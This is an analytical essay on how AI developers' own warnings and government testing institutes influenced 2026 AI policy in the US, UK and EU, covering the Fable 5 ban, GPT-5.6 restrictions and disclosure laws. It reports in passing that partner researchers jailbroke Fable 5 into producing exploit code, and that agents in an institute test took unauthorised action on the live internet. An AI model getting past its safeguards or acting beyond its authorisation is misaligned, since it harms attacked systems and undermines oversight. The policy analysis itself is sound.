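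The opposite argument depends on what economists call a costly signal, a statement that would be expensive to make if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that the company would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If warnings are good publicity, the company might also issue one about a harmless model 60% of the time. A warning would then multiply the odds of danger by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, raising the official's estimate only to 27%. If a warning means giving up months of sales, the company might issue a false one only 5% of the time. A warning would then multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, raising the estimate to 82%.

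In November 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, cited warnings from AI companies' own employees when he called for independent examiners inside the companies. Axios had reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Kelly as saying, "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm." Senator Bernie Sanders used the fears of AI's creators to argue for a halt to advanced development.

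It is less clear whether a company sacrifices anything overall by warning about its own model. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time, but it gained enormous publicity. The Straits Times opinion column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* compares this with 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and later released it without serious consequences. It also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case. A warning from an employee who resigns is harder to dismiss. According to Alexander, Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI.

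Lawyers tended to think this argument about motives missed the main problem. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, accepts the company's account of the danger and calls its decision to limit access reasonable. It objects that no regulator could have demanded that decision and no government could have stopped a company that chose differently. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames Congress in particular, since only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models.

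### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview helped to change American policy. The Brennan Center and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, list the model among the reasons for the June 2026 executive order on testing. The Trump administration had come to office promising to remove AI rules, so the order is some evidence that officials did not simply ignore companies. However, the UK institute had already confirmed part of Anthropic's claim, and Klare also mentions rogue behaviour by AI models and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much the company's own word influenced the decision.

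Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after the order. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

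The evidence behind the ban came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes Sacks citing a report from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

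Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop also thought it odd that officials had acted on a report whose findings were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

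The US institute seems to have run its own test of the model days before Anthropic took it offline, Transformer reported, and officials briefed the institute's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. But the results seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

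Officials acted on a company's evidence within three days of the release, but they discounted the developer's reassurance. Sacks had spent a year accusing Anthropic of exaggerating danger. He now accused it of playing danger down, which he called inconsistent for a company that markets itself on safety. His two accusations can be reconciled, since a developer may gain from frightening people about AI in general while also wanting to keep its own product on sale.

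The ban also suggests that the government did have power over releases. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. The US government had in effect taken two models off the market worldwide, two months after Just Security had written that no government could stop such a release. But it lacked a procedure linking that power to evidence. No rule specified which tests officials should consult, how serious a jailbreak had to be, or how Anthropic could contest the finding.

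Anthropic and the government spent about the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In his letter to Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he mentioned the company's agreement to detect and address security risks. He did not cite a test result in either quoted statement.

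The institute did test the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The public learned the institute's opinion from Anthropic, which wrote that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the institute thought this of the old ones too, its opinion casts doubt on the reason for the ban. But that month officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments, so readers had to rely on the banned company's account of the institute's conclusions.

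Politics may explain more of this than any test does. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center reports that some people questioned whether this dispute influenced the ban, and that the administration's allies denied it did.

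### The delay of GPT-5.6

Officials treated OpenAI more gently. Less than two weeks after the ban, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

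The reason, according to Axios's unnamed source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were therefore comparing it with Mythos, whose reputation came largely from Anthropic's warnings and the UK institute's tests. They had also seen evidence from OpenAI, which had been showing them GPT-5.6 for about a month. They did not publicly cite a score or a named test.

OpenAI's own assessment was fairly reassuring. It said that Sol, the most powerful version, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell below the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI also said it had used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own system, Fortune (2026) reported. The launch on 26 June was still restricted to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complained that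 the process kept the best tools from defenders as well as other users.

The US institute mattered more here than in the Fable case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with the situation, reported that the wider release in July followed additional testing by the institute, and that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Lutnick had wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model. Transformer, however, described the institute as only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then release it. Both accounts may be right, since officials can require a test without letting the testers decide when to release the model.

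A White House official denied that any approval had been given, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the executive order, which bars compulsory licensing. But a company that had just seen its main rival lose two models to an export ban had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Because the process was informal, there was also no written decision in which officials had to identify their evidence.

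### Britain's advice and the debate over compulsory testing

British ministers had a better-funded tester with closer ties to government. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute published its results on Mythos Preview in April, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic alone for evidence that the model was a real advance in hacking.

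Britain responded mostly with security advice from the institute and the NCSC, and did not ban or delay either company's model. That may have been sensible, since the tests did not show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended network, and a warning gives companies time to repair their systems. But Britain took milder action than a government that acted on a report from Amazon, even though it had better evidence, with named results from its own testers.

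In July, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary testing system to Parliament but did not rule out legislation to make testing compulsory, according to eWeek. He based his argument on the access that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute. If the most important developers cooperate, a law might add paperwork and damage a relationship that produces useful tests.

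The weakness in this argument is that a law would make the least difference for the three companies he listed. It would matter most for a developer that refuses to cooperate, or one that cooperates today and stops after a critical report. In January Narayan had declined to tell Parliament whether xAI and Meta gave the institute similar access. A law would also let the institute publish with less fear of losing access.

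Three weeks after Narayan's evidence, agents in one of the institute's own tests took unauthorised action on the live internet. As eWeek points out, a law requiring tests would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Covering only the model could miss much of the danger, but including every agent built on it would extend the law to thousands of products that the developer did not make. In August the British government had still not committed to compulsory testing.

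### Warnings in September and the White House accord

In September 2026 the companies' warnings became much stronger. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. If a warning is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's commercial interest, these should have been hard to ignore.

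Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which he signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (September 2026) describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) describes it as an agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves.

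The accord's reported terms concern how companies organise their checks, not what any model did in a test, and they do not address the critical findings on GPT-6 Astra that the UK institute had published the day before. Of the decisions considered here, the accord fits Sacks's view best, because Trump openly dismissed the companies' alarm and gave them much less regulation than OpenAI had requested. But he also saw AI as a source of economic growth and a contest with China, and he might have refused binding rules regardless of the quality or source of the evidence.

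Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US institute, saw a different kind of self-interest. Shortly before the accord, he told the Associated Press that the companies were planning to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to do it. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has tested models for these companies, so he has a stake in how they choose evaluators, though his criticism is specific. OpenAI's warnings and its request for compulsory rules may be sincere, but the arrangements it accepts in the meantime still leave it considerable control over what outsiders find.

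Members of Congress reacted more strongly to Coxon's resignation than to earlier statements by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that the response included Republicans such as Ted Cruz as well as Democrats who do not usually argue forcefully about AI. This supports the view that warnings carry weight when people give something up to make them, though this one came from a former employee, not from the company itself. It also came after months of incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems, so politicians may have been ready to respond anyway.

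Published company evidence could also give politicians something to investigate. On 9 September, two weeks after OpenAI published its detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents and answers to 16 questions about it. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A private briefing would have left him much less to question. But the calls for action did not quickly produce a federal law, and in late November Senator Brian Schatz was still objecting to plans to leave the matter until the next year.

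### Turning voluntary reports into legal duties

State and European lawmakers had already begun requiring companies to report some information. Their laws left most of the testing to developers but specified what companies had to disclose and to whom.

California adopted this approach after a more ambitious bill failed. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Critics said the bill relied on computing power, a poor proxy for risk, and would discourage open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

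SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

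| Rules | What developers must publish | What only officials receive | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | a safety framework, and a report on each new model summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments | summaries of risks from models used inside the company; reports of serious incidents | the attorney general, who can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | information about safety practices and model capabilities | reports of safety incidents, due within 72 hours | a new state office and the attorney general |
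| EU, AI Act and code of practice | summaries, if needed to assess or reduce a serious risk | the full model report; reports of serious incidents | the Commission's AI Office, which can test the model itself |

The main change in California's SB 53 was to legally require something like a system card. A developer can no longer release a major model and publish its risk assessments weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers another reason to be honest. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

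The law does much less to make government testers' findings public. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not publish their results. Anthropic's 90-word passage on the government tests of Claude Opus 4 might well have met this requirement. Developers can also cut trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, which is more than readers learn from an ordinary system card.

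Just Security points out that under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state can demand information but cannot halt a release or require a particular safeguard. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer still decides how to measure that risk and how much to accept, so an attorney general may find it easier to prove that a developer broke its own policy than that the policy was too weak.

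Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. An auditor can compare a company's published claims with its internal records, as METR did at Anthropic. But an annual audit is better suited to checking a company's general practices than each model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within six months, and an auditor visiting once a year could easily arrive after a model had been in public use for months.

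Some lawmakers also want oversight of the auditors themselves. In September 2026, California passed a separate law governing how independent auditors evaluate AI products, the first state law of its kind, according to The Straits Times. In Congress, six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit. A related draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the US institute license and oversee private auditors, though Transformer notes that companies would still not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

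The EU gives its regulator more power but makes less of the evidence public. A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a full report on its model, including the risk assessment and safeguards, around the time of release. The code also usually requires independent outside evaluation. The public gets a summary only if publishing it would help people assess or reduce the risk. The UK institute also used to share its results mainly inside government. The AI Office, however, can demand more information, test a model itself and, as a last resort, have the Commission restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

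Those enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, too late for the release of Mythos Preview or the June decisions in Washington. Just Security also objects that neither the Act nor the code specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk. A company may therefore give the AI Office an honest report on a dangerous model and then argue that its safeguards are good enough. The AI Office can disagree and, unlike the UK and US institutes, has the legal power to act on its disagreement.

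### Whether more publication would have changed policy

Nobody can know how policy would have developed if the two institutes had published more. Comparing Britain with the US gives only a rough idea, because the countries differ in much more than their testing bodies. Most leading developers are American, and the US government had an export law it could use against their models. The British government was also more willing to let its institute publish. If a government that already takes AI seriously is more likely to allow publication, any stronger policy that follows may come from that existing concern rather than from the reports.

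In the Fable case, the main decision-makers would probably have learned little from publication, because they could already ask the institute for its results. Publication could have made more difference to people outside the administration. If the institute had published its view of the safeguards before the ban, Congress and the press could have asked Lutnick why he was relying on Amazon's report instead. A result critical of the safeguards might equally have strengthened his case and prolonged the ban.

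The effect on legislation is just as uncertain. Alarming government results on named American models could have given lawmakers a better reason to require testing than a company's warnings. But regular public reports might instead have persuaded them that the voluntary system was working and made SB 53 seem less necessary. When California passed that law in September 2025, the US institute's last report devoted to an American model was nine months old.
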